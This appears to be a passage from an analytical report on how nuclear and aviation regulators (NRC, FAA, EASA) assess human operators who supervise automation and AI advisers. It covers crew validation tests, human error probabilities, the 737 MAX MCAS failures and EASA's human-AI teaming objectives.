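Analysts whose HEP estimates differ by a factor of 100 will still agree that total risk roughly doubles if the operators always fail. A company can therefore show that an action matters without knowing how often AI advice will mislead operators. The Fussell-Vesely figure depends heavily on the HEP, so an optimistic estimate can make an action look unimportant by that measure.

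For each listed action, the company has to explain how its division of work, task analysis, displays, procedures and training make errors less likely and easier to correct. Each action should also appear in the crew tests. The element sets no maximum human error probability (HEP), so designers use the HEP to decide where to concentrate their effort, and a low value isn't enough to pass the review.

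The NRC also wants crews to test the PRA's assumptions, such as how operators will diagnose a fault, before analysts finalize its numbers.

### Testing the finished control room

Before the crew tests, the company compares the interface with its task analysis and with design guidelines. It has to record a "human engineering discrepancy" if a display is missing, lacks the precision a task needs or serves no task. Such a check could have caught the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island, which didn't show whether the valve had closed.

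Integrated system validation then tests the people, procedures and equipment together. The company uses a simulator that closely reproduces the control room, including its lighting, noise and data delays. Scenarios should range from normal operation to severe accidents and include failures of instruments and displays. The NRC also wants problems that procedures don't fully cover. One example is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed, so the crew must infer the cause from slight changes in pressure and water level. Some scenarios should be designed to provoke errors, to show whether crews can recover. The company should not fill the test with textbook accidents or scenarios it expects to go well.

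Participants should resemble the people who will run the plant. The company should leave out its own designers, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen for their skill. Participants train until their performance levels off but don't rehearse the scenarios.

The company measures whether the plant stays within its limits, how quickly and accurately the crew completes each task, and how much effort the crew spends finding the right screen. It also measures workload and situation awareness, which is how well the crew's understanding of the plant matches its real condition. For each measure, the company must set and justify a criterion and say whether the measure decides if the design passes or only helps explain what happened. The justification can be an engineering calculation, a comparison with existing control rooms or expert judgement. NUREG-0711 does not include a human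 error probability (HEP) among its validation criteria.

If a crew misses a pass/fail criterion, the company has to correct the problem before the NRC accepts the design, and show that the correction works and causes no new problems. Normally it repeats the type of test that exposed the problem. It may leave a smaller discrepancy uncorrected if it can justify that, but it has to consider the combined effect of several small ones, and whether one bad label suggests that there are others.

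A design that fails a crew test can be corrected and retested. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its safety evaluation of the US460 reactor from the American developer NuScale, includes an acceptance criterion that crews can satisfy at the first attempt or "upon remediation of failures". This is reasonable for a test meant to improve a design, but it means that the final pass provides little evidence about the failure rate. If a confusing display caused one crew in five to fail and the correction did nothing, two new crews would still both succeed 64% of the time. A convincing explanation of why the first crew failed is better evidence than the successful rerun.

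### Twenty-two people and two crews per scenario

NuScale had already taken an earlier design through the whole process. In that design, operators run twelve small reactors from one control room. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, the equivalent chapter of its 2020 evaluation, describes the crew tests in detail.

The 22 participants were nine formerly licensed operators, eight people who had worked as unlicensed operators or run Navy reactors, and five engineering graduates with no operating experience. They had nine weeks of classroom training and ten on the simulator. Testing took seven weeks, and NRC staff watched two of them. NuScale departed from the guidance by using some of its designers as observers, arguing that they knew what the design was supposed to achieve. The staff accepted this because two independent observers also took part and serious problems were identified using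 objective criteria.

The PRA had identified two important human actions. For tasks that directly limit core damage or a large release, NuScale set a limit of 75% of the time available. This is looser than the 50% limit for manual actions in a fire, where the suggested time available is twice the time needed. The crews needed no more than 28% of the time available for the two important actions. Workload was low and situation awareness was high. The crews made several errors, none of which affected safety or involved the wrong equipment.

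NuScale's plan called for at least two crews to perform each scenario. NRC staff were concerned that this gave users too few chances to find problems, and that the results might not predict performance in a real plant. Two trials are weak evidence, since by the formula for error-free trials, two successes out of two are compatible with a failure probability of up to 78%. If a design flaw defeats half of all crews, two crews have a 75% chance of exposing it, but if it defeats one crew in ten, the chance is only 19%. If the less frequent flaw affects ten different scenarios, the chance rises to about 88% over 20 trials, though this figure is optimistic because the same crews perform more than one scenario.

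Larger tests give more confidence but cost more. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) accept this trade-off in *Integrated System Validation*, the NRC's report on methods for these tests, and advise testing fewer crews when a plant's safety depends less on its operators. NuScale's design fits that description, since its standard accident analyses do not rely on any operator action. NRC staff concluded that the test results were evidence that the design supports safe operation.

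That conclusion is easier to defend as a judgement about the design than as a prediction of how often operators will err. A crew test can show whether the cause of an error is a badly placed alarm, a confusing procedure or too much work at once, which an estimated human error probability of 0.02 can't. When workload or situation awareness crossed a threshold, NuScale interviewed the operators to find out whether something in the interface had made the task harder. If one crew struggles for an identifiable reason, the designers can fix the problem without testing 300 crews.

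The same test is poor at revealing rare failures, and probably poor at revealing misplaced trust. In NuScale's tests, NRC staff noticed no errors of commission, such as acting on a wrong diagnosis, but acknowledged that such a small sample was unlikely to show any.

### Changes at existing plants

Modifying an operating plant may change what its operators have to do, for example by replacing an automatic action with a manual one. The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764, 2007) matches the depth of the human factors review to the risk of the change.

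Staff begin with the effect of the whole modification on the frequency of core damage, using the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174. If the change is temporary, they also take account of how long it will last. They then calculate the two importance measures for the human action. To deal with uncertainty about how reliable the operators are, they set the probability of failure to 1 and see how much the risk rises. Staff can adjust the result for things that the PRA doesn't capture, such as poor support for the task, before they choose a level of review:

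| Risk | Human factors review |
|---|---|
| High (Level I) | Most of the elements in NUREG-0711 |
| Medium (Level II) | Similar topics in less depth, with more freedom over methods |
| Low (Level III) | Minimal or none |

If the company hasn't based its request on risk, staff use general information about which actions tend to matter at similar plants.

This method suits an AI adviser quite well. A diagnostic tool changes the demands of a task even if the operator still turns the same switch, and companies are supposed to identify actions whose demands have changed. Because NRC staff assume that the operator's action fails, a company can't avoid a detailed review just by claiming that operators will catch the tool's mistakes. The method's weakness is that it relies on the company to list the affected actions, so the screening may never start if the company treats the tool as an optional extra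 that changes nobody's task.

### Scaled reviews for new reactors

The NRC developed NUREG-0711 around large water-cooled reactors. Some newer designs may have no conventional control room and few or no operators on site. In March 2026 the NRC issued the final version of its guidance on scalable reviews for Part 53, the optional framework for new reactors. Staff now build a separate review plan for each application in five steps:

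1. Describe the plant and the role of its people and automation.
2. Pick out the features that may need a human factors review.
3. Decide which of the company's design and testing activities to examine.
4. Choose the standards to apply.
5. Assemble the plan.

Staff can therefore concentrate on what is new or risky instead of working through all twelve elements. They can also use the guidance when a company applying under the older rules proposes an alternative to NUREG-0711.

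The change makes the reviewer's early choices more important. Part 53 allows a company to use another kind of risk evaluation instead of a PRA, and the NRC tells staff to use that evaluation as they would a PRA. An evaluation without probabilities may still identify an important action, but it can't rank actions by the measures in the leak example. Reviewers can examine an AI adviser closely if they decide it deserves attention, but no later step is designed to catch one they miss at the second step.

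### Automation and AI advice

Staff use *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) to review the details of an interface. Its fourth revision was published in January 2026 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). The automation section covers systems that act only with the operator's consent, systems that act unless the operator objects, and computerised operator support systems. A tool that diagnoses faults and recommends a response would fit best under operator support. The revision updated five other sections and added one on how the parts of an interface work together. The automation section received only general changes to wording and format, so the advice that applies most directly to AI tools is essentially unchanged.

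In July 2026 Morrow and Hughes Green, who also co-wrote the new NUREG-0700, described how digital supervision changes an operator's job. Operators in older plants could notice a fault from a vibration or a sound, but those in new plants will depend entirely on their displays and have long quiet periods followed by sudden bursts of work. They list new errors operators could make, such as misjudging which mode the automation is in or acting on the wrong reactor. They recommend displays that make clear what the automation is about to do, and regular practice for rare events. They warn against trusting automation too much but don't use the term "automation bias" or discuss AI.

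Two documents from 2024 do address AI. An analysis that the NRC commissioned identifies where the agency's existing regulations and guides may not fit the technology, and a paper that the NRC wrote with the British and Canadian regulators offers general principles for AI in nuclear applications. Neither sets a level of operator performance for companies to reach. The NRC's design guidelines and review guidance don't set a minimum for people who receive AI advice either.

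A company could still test such people under the existing guidance. In one validation scenario, the adviser could confidently name the wrong cooling line. The pass/fail criterion could be that the crew rejects the diagnosis before isolating a healthy line, and a diagnostic measure could record when the crew first compared the diagnosis with the raw readings. If both crews isolated the wrong line, the designers would know they had a serious problem. If both caught the mistake, the company would have learned little about how often other crews would catch it, or how the same crews would perform after a year of good advice. Performance monitoring, the last element of NUREG-0711, could help show changes over time if the company kept planting wrong diagnoses in simulator training and counted how many the operators accepted.

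## Aircraft certification: equipment gets a probability and the crew an assumption

Aircraft regulators set strict numerical limits on how often equipment may fail, and they rely on pilots to deal with many of the failures. But they don't ask manufacturers to estimate how often pilots will make mistakes in doing so. If the pilots have a clear indication and a manageable task, the safety analysis assumes they will succeed.

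The equipment rule is section 25.1309 of the American standards for large aeroplanes. It is binding, and EASA has an equivalent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, gives guidance on how to comply in an advisory circular. The current version, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), replaced one from 1988.

### One in a billion

The manufacturer works out how each system could fail and classifies each "failure condition" by its effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be:

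| Class | Typical effect | Term in the rule | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | None | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller safety margins | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

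The rule contains only the terms, and the circular gives the figures. The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, so it limited all the systems together to one per 10 million flight hours. It later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

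No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also generally considers a probability calculation insufficient unless engineering judgement supports it.

### How the crew enters the analysis

Suppose a fault makes a display show the wrong airspeed. The pilots could lose the aircraft if they believe it, but if they notice and switch to a working display, the fault only adds to their workload. The manufacturer can take the crew's response into account when it classifies the failure, and a failure classified as major is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

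To claim this credit, the manufacturer should check that the system gives the indication in all the relevant conditions, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists judge whether this is so, and in complex cases the manufacturer may have to confirm their judgement in a simulator or in flight.

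The FAA does not ask manufacturers for a human error probability. Its circular describes "quantitative assessments" of crew error as "not currently considered feasible", and EASA's acceptable means of compliance, AMC 25.1309, uses the same phrase. If the crew can recognise the indication and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may assume the action will succeed. It can also use this assumption in its numerical calculations if the action doesn't require exceptional skill or strength. If the manufacturer can't rely on the crew, it has to change the task or the system.

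An AI adviser fits this scheme only partly. The circular gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its failures can be grouped as false alerts, misleading information and missing predictions. A manufacturer could classify an adviser's failures in the same way. The three checks, however, assume that the crew receives some indication of the failure. When an adviser recommends an unsuitable airport without indicating any uncertainty, no warning light comes on, and the crew has to notice that the advice conflicts with other information. EASA has drafted separate objectives for machine learning, but section 25.1309 contains no provision specific to this problem.

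### Designing for error

A second binding rule, section 25.1302, covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. EASA adopted its version in 2007 and the FAA followed in 2013. The FAA's proposal, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2011), explains that the aim is to reduce errors caused by design and to help crews detect and manage the errors they still make.

Controls and displays must give trained pilots what they need for their tasks, clearly and in a form that suits the urgency. Pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. The equipment must behave predictably and allow pilots to intervene. It must also, "to the extent practicable", help them manage errors reasonably expected in service, for example by making a wrong entry easy to spot and reverse.

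The requirement to help manage errors excludes skill errors in manual flying, malicious acts, reckless acts, and acts committed under violence or threats. However, a committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process recommended that safety assessments consider skill-related errors, according to an FAA action plan (2022). None of the four exclusions covers a conscientious pilot who accepts a wrong recommendation, so the rule applies to automation bias.

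To show compliance, the manufacturer lists the crew's tasks and the design features that affect them, and agrees with the regulator on how closely to examine each. Novel, complex or highly integrated features get more attention. For a familiar switch, a comparison with an approved design may be enough. A new display may need an analysis of likely errors, then simulator evaluations in which pilots fly normal and failure scenarios, and finally tests in the aircraft. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2022) proposed new guidance on this process, with sample tables for planning the evidence. The rule sets no maximum error rate, so a pilot's mistake in the simulator leads to questions about the design, much as it does in an NRC control room review.

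### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed the weakness of assuming that the crew will respond. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. One faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds later.

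*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes how Boeing analysed this failure. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, and that they would immediately trim away any heavy control forces and follow memorised procedures. Boeing made the same assumptions about the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

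The FAA also set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) sets out the assumed timing. Pilots would take one second to recognise the problem and three to react, and MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second:

4 seconds × 0.27 degrees per second ≈ 1.1 degrees

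A movement of that size should have been easy to correct. On the accident flights, the first activations lasted nine or ten seconds, which at the same rate is a movement of about two and a half degrees.

The panel found no studies to support the four seconds. The times came from instructions telling test pilots how long to wait before responding to a fault, and the three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when pilots constantly watched the autopilot. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. FAA studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots, too, took substantially longer than the times in the guidance, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

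Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that could cause it. The pilots in the test saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had one warning that pilots might respond too slowly. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

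Three crews faced the fault on the flights that the NTSB describes:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Switched off the electric trim, briefly restored it, then switched it off for good | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 automatic movements, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Switched off the electric trim with the nose still trimmed down, and later apparently restored it | 157 people died |

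Two failures in three flights are hard to reconcile with an analysis that assumes the crew always copes. They can't establish an error rate, though, especially as investigators looked at these flights because of the crashes. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that investigators had found a gap between the assumptions behind the MAX's certification and what these crews faced.

### What the investigators recommended

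The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers of all large American airliners consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. Manufacturers would then have to change designs, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules.

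Another recommendation was for diagnostic tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first. These tools make sense for a crew facing several alarms at once, but they also give pilots a new kind of advice that can be wrong. A manufacturer would then have to validate the assumption that pilots notice when the tool has misdiagnosed the fault.

The JATR recommended that the FAA base pilot response times on scientific studies that allow for surprise and real operating conditions. Manufacturers would have to justify a response time for each failure, and test pilots would have to wait that long before starting to recover. The JATR also recommended a review of Boeing's four-second assumption.

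The panel also found that Boeing had not identified MCAS as a system that had to comply with section 25.1302, so nobody assessed it against that rule on crew error. MCAS was supposed to work in the background without pilot action, which may explain the omission. A manufacturer could make the same mistake with an AI tool that filters or ranks information before the pilots see it.

### The reforms

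Several inquiries questioned the assumptions about pilots, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, quotes the parts that concern pilots' responses:

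- Section 115 tells the FAA to write rules requiring a safety assessment of significant changes to an existing design, using "realistic pilot response times".
- Section 119 orders an expert review of the assumptions. It also bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times, based on tests, analysis or another technical method and on scientific consensus.
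- Section 128 requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their operational evaluations.

The prohibition in section 119 takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations to implement the expert review. The prohibition covers passenger aircraft with at least 30 seats and their cargo versions.

In August 2024 the FAA revised section 25.1309 and issued the current circular, partly to carry out section 115. The FAA now asks manufacturers to consider pilots' response times and what would happen if the crew responded late or not at all. It also warns them not to use crew action as a substitute for proper design. On its web page *Certification Reform Efforts*, the FAA reports that it has expanded its own evaluation of manufacturers' assumptions about human factors, including response times.

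Industry has developed most of the methods for testing these assumptions. In 2023 GAMA reported that manufacturers had no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in their hazard assessments, although EASA had published a memo on human factors in such assessments the year before. The working group proposed that industry develop methods for validating assumptions, demonstrating response times and choosing representative pilots. GAMA (2024) then provided a method for predicting crew errors by analysing the crew's tasks. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) gives advice on which pilots should take part in tests.

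In August 2026 the FAA was seeking comments on an update to its guidance on flight-deck controls, including touchscreens and speech recognition, according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026).

These reforms moved regulators towards tested assumptions rather than probabilities. In 2024, the FAA kept the phrase "not currently considered feasible".

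Test results also depend on who runs the test. After the two MAX crashes, as part of the work to return the aircraft to service, the FAA used a simulator to test pilots' reaction times to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the test.

### Why not estimate the probability?

The FAA's circular doesn't explain why it considers estimating the probability of crew error infeasible, but certification engineers have a reasonable case for that view. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry, quoted by the NTSB, found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The JATR found that response times depend on the malfunction, the circumstances, the action required and the individual pilot. Serious failures are also rare, so flight records contain few examples, and a simulator programme would need about 300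 error-free trials to support an error rate as low as 1%.

Engineers have more success with numbers that describe typical performance. EASA's 2022 proposal would let manufacturers use evacuation rates from full-scale demonstrations to calculate how quickly passengers could leave an aircraft floating on water. One demonstration can show roughly how fast people move through an exit, but it provides little evidence of how often a trained crew will misread an unusual failure.

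Manufacturers could also misuse a number for human error. If a system fails once in a million flight hours, a human error probability (HEP) of 0.001 would lower the calculated catastrophe rate to one in a billion, and the manufacturer might see no reason to improve the system. The FAA already does without a number for some evacuation equipment. Too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate a probability, so the FAA exempts this equipment from the numerical limits and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

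Critics reply that the analysis contains a probability anyway. If the manufacturer treats the crew's action as accomplished, it has in effect set the probability of failure to zero. Take the wrong airspeed display again, and suppose it occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major failure. To keep the resulting catastrophes to one in a billion, the crew could fail no more often than this:

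0.000000001 / 0.00001 = 0.0001

That is once in 10,000 occasions. A company running a process plant can't normally claim that an operator fails less than once in 10 times, and SPAR-H starts from one failure in 100 for a diagnosis. If pilots failed once in 100 times, catastrophes would be 100 times as frequent as the limit allows. The figure of one in 10,000 never appears in the analysis, so nobody has to defend it.

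The critics are right about the arithmetic, and the imprecision of human error probabilities (HEPs) is a weaker objection than it seems, because equipment failure rates are imprecise too. The FAA allows for this by accepting calculated values up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic failures. HEPs are much less certain, but even a rough estimate would show that it is wrong to assume an error probability of zero. In 2019 the NTSB thought that more rigorous ways to assess pilots' responses had probably become available, though it asked for validated assumptions rather than error probabilities.

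Testing the assumption answers only part of the criticism. If 20 crews out of 20 respond correctly in a realistic simulator, up to 14% of crews could still fail, but the analysis would still treat the correct response as certain. A more useful safeguard is to analyze what happens if the crew does nothing, as NRC staff do when they set an operator's failure probability to 1. If Boeing had assumed that pilots would not stop MCAS, it would have had to classify the failure as catastrophic, and the rule would have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could cause that failure.

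This safeguard can't cover everything, because pilots have to respond to some failures whatever the design, such as an engine failure during take-off. In those cases the manufacturer still has to rely on the crew, and a rough error rate would at least help it decide which responses to test most thoroughly.

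## EASA guidance on human-AI teaming: numbers for the model, design objectives for the person

Since 2021 EASA has published guidance on how certification should change when aviation equipment uses machine learning. EASA wants companies to measure how well the AI performs and, in some cases, to turn the result into a failure probability. It also asks them to design carefully for the pilots and controllers who use the AI and to test the design with users, but it sets no limit on how often those users may be wrong.

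### Who decides and who oversees

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority the person keeps:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Makes every decision | A display that detects nearby aircraft |
| 1B | Helps the person choose between options | Makes every decision | A tool that suggests where to divert |
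| 2A | Acts, and makes some decisions, under the person's direction | Can check every decision and stop every action | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Makes some decisions by itself and shares tasks with the person | Can stop every action, but has only part of the authority | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Steps in after an alert, if safety requires it | One operator overseeing a fleet of drones |
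| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing | A fully autonomous flight |

AI advice belongs at Level 1 because the person still makes the decision, even if it is only whether to accept or change a suggested radio frequency. At Level 2, the AI can act and the person supervises. The person can cross-check each decision a Level 2A system makes. A Level 2B system makes some decisions that nobody has checked, but the person can still intervene in every action.

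A company gives the whole system one fixed level, based on the most the system can do, and chooses the higher level if in doubt. The level depends little on how dangerous a failure would be, so a Level 1A display can be critical to safety.

EASA expects Level 1A systems to leave the user's job unchanged, so it considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient for them. That expectation seems too optimistic. Pilots whose display has highlighted every nearby aircraft for a year may well look out of the window less, and then miss one that the display fails to detect.

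### Drafts, proposals and Article 108

EASA (2026) summarised its work on AI for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. None of these documents was a binding rule at that point:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published, but not definitive guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications, open for comment for three months |
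| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft, open for comment until 12 August 2026 |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Would apply the specifications to each area of aviation |

The levels above and the objectives below come from Issue 02. They can affect a company before they become law, because EASA can attach special conditions to the certification of a particular product. EASA was using its earlier concept papers this way in 2023.

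Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) notes that the human user of a Level 3 system may be elsewhere or absent altogether.

EASA wrote the NPA in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14. Those requirements reach aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. A manufacturer would therefore show EASA that its system meets aviation rules, and those rules would determine what oversight means in a cockpit or control room. EASA lists Regulation 2017/373, which governs changes to air traffic services, among the rules this project concerns.

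In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the NPA's provisions on explanations and human-centred design should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, 120magl's explainer for drone pilots, reports that the proposed risk assessment rates how likely each hazard is per operating hour, while the provision on human-centred design covers explanations, shared awareness of the situation, the division of tasks and error management. If this is accurate, the NPA, like Issue 02, uses numbers for the system and design objectives for the person.

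Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* reports that EASA has moved over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, a change from Issue 02. This is sensible because human factors specialists can test whether people rely on a system too much.

### A failure probability for the model

Aviation regulators normally ask for failure probabilities only for hardware. For conventional software, they expect the company to follow a strict development process rather than estimate how likely the software is to contain a mistake. Machine learning is different because a trained model gets some cases wrong even when nothing is broken, and the company can count those errors.

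Objective SA-01 in Issue 02 calls for a safety assessment of every system that contains AI. EASA adds "anticipated means of compliance", which are early suggestions for how to meet an objective. Under one of them, MOC-SA-01-7, when the safety assessment has to be quantitative, the company should use its performance measurements to estimate conservatively how probable each type of AI failure is.

Suppose a system uses camera images to find the runway and shows the pilot which path to fly. In the data used to develop it, the model gets the runway's position wrong in 2 images out of 1,000. Models usually do somewhat worse on new data, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. If the company can show that the gap is no larger than 1 in 1,000, it should assume this error rate in service:

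0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003

EASA points out that such figures are averages. If all the errors occur in the 5% of approaches made in fog, the error rate in fog is 0.003 / 0.05, or 6%. The company should therefore look for conditions in which the model does unusually badly, then restrict its use or change the design. It also has to work out how other parts of the system, such as a conventional program that rejects implausible positions, affect the error rate. If the company relies on two models to check each other, it should verify that their errors are uncorrelated.

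EASA acknowledges that linking the performance of a machine-learning model to the probabilities in a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

### The errors EASA expects people to make

EASA expects AI to introduce new kinds of human error and lists over-reliance first. As systems become more reliable, people will depend on them without fully understanding their limits, which makes an error more likely when the AI fails. The operator in the earlier control-room example stopped checking for the same reason.

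The list also includes decisions based on more information than the user can follow, biased training data, failures that nobody has trained for, unfamiliar interfaces, and opaque models whose output the user can't verify. EASA then goes through the traditional categories of human error:

| Type of error | How AI could contribute |
|---|---|
| Commission | The user accepts a wrong output without examining it |
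| Omission | The user thinks the AI is handling a task that is actually the user's |
| Slip | The user has more outputs to acknowledge and approve, so more chances to approve one by accident |
| Lapse | The user forgets to look up relevant information, believing that the AI has dealt with it |
| Mistake | The user misapplies the AI's solution or ignores other evidence |

EASA's example of omission is narrower than the definition used in research on automation bias.

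EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B. It doesn't estimate how much more likely, or how common they are at Level 1B. At Level 2B it also wants the AI to be able to propose alternatives and argue for its position. That could help a pilot spot a weak recommendation but also make a wrong one more convincing.

### Design objectives for the person

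Five objectives in Issue 02 deal with these errors:

- **HF-26:** minimise the likelihood of errors caused by the design.
- **HF-27:** minimise the likelihood of errors in how the person and the AI share information and work.
- **HF-28:** make the system tolerant of users' errors.
- **HF-29:** give users opportunities to detect their errors.
- **HF-30:** inform users efficiently once an error has been detected.

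To meet HF-26, a company should find out what users need, keep the interface simple, predict common types of error and test the system with as broad a range of users as possible. EASA does not say how many users should take part or what share of them should succeed. It also sets no endpoint for "minimise", so the company and the regulator have to agree on when the design is good enough.

The suggestions for the last three objectives mostly concern wrong inputs. The system should check that a pilot has typed a number where one is needed, read the entry back, explain what is wrong and offer a chance to correct it. These checks do little against automation bias. If a diversion tool recommends an unsuitable airport and the pilot presses "accept", they would not catch the mistake, because the input is valid and matches the tool's recommendation.

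Explanations are better suited to this problem. Under another objective, EXP-12, an explanation should help the user judge whether the AI's decision is appropriate, for example by showing which data the AI used and how much weight it gave each factor. A pilot who sees that the tool relied on an old weather report has a reason to doubt its recommendation.

EASA lets designers adjust the amount of detail in an explanation to the user's trust, because people who trust a system may accept a shorter one. Pilots who trust the system more would then get less help noticing its errors. EASA also advises short explanations when time is critical, since users can't read a long one in an emergency. A company should therefore test whether users can still recognise bad advice when they see only the short version.

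HF-27 comes closest to setting a standard for human performance. Pilots check each other's work, and EASA warns that this cross-checking may suffer if an AI system replaces one of them. Under HF-27, the company should review its procedures so that checking is at least as effective as it was with two people.

EASA does not specify how to measure this. The company could plant errors in simulator sessions and count how many two pilots catch and how many a pilot working with AI catches. If the two pilots miss 5% and the pilot with AI misses 10%, a conventional statistical test needs about 435 planted errors for each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 20 errors each, the test would probably show no clear difference.

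Human factors specialists have drawn up more detailed requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Companies can adapt these to a design's stage of development. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, aim to ensure that AI-based automation is safe, human-centred, trustworthy and ethical. Kirwan also helped to develop CARA, the method for estimating controllers' error probabilities.

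### Is the difference justified?

Measuring the model more strictly than the person makes practical sense. A company can quickly run a model on 3,000 recorded approaches, but 3,000 simulator sessions with pilots would take years.

Issue 02 covers only models that the company freezes before approval, so a model's measured error rate should remain valid as long as the operating conditions don't change. But an error rate measured in pilots' first week with the tool may be wrong a year later, because pilots learn, forget and get used to the tool.

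EASA treats the user much as regulators already treat conventional software, which they approve without a failure probability. The comparison is limited because engineers can permanently correct a software fault but not a pilot's tendency to trust a system that is nearly always right.

The drawback is that precision about the model can hide how little anyone knows about the person. In the runway example, the company could work hard to halve the generalisation gap, which would lower the model's error rate from 0.003 to 0.0025:

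| Model's error rate | Pilot misses 10% of errors | Pilot misses 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |
| 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |

Improving the model reduces undetected errors by a sixth. An inattentive pilot misses five times as many errors as an attentive one, but EASA doesn't ask the company to find out how attentive its pilots are.

Under the existing guidance, a company could measure how often pilots accept unsafe recommendations. EASA wants the company to define measurements, target values and thresholds for checking that its design assumptions still hold once the system is in use. EASA mainly has the AI's operating conditions in mind, but "pilots reject unsafe recommendations" is a design assumption too. EASA also wants the system to log users' errors. If the log included every recommendation, whether the pilot accepted it and whether it later proved wrong,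 the company could calculate a human error probability from ordinary use. This could take a long time because wrong recommendations may be rare, but the company wouldn't have to introduce errors deliberately.

### The bar on critical functions

For now, EASA limits how much harm a failure of the AI could do. Aircraft makers develop each component to an assurance level that reflects the worst result of its failure. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA will not initially accept AI at levels A or B, and it has an equivalent limit for air traffic systems. If a model has learned from unlabelled data, EASA accepts it only at level D.

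Manufacturers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level because another part of the design limits the harm it could do. EASA does not allow this for components that contain AI.

EASA says it set the bar because it lacks operational experience and some of the methods needed to show that AI is safe enough for the most critical functions. The bar also reduces the need to rely on people to catch the AI's errors. If a failure can have no worse than a major effect, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, a pilot who misses an error is unlikely to cause a disaster.

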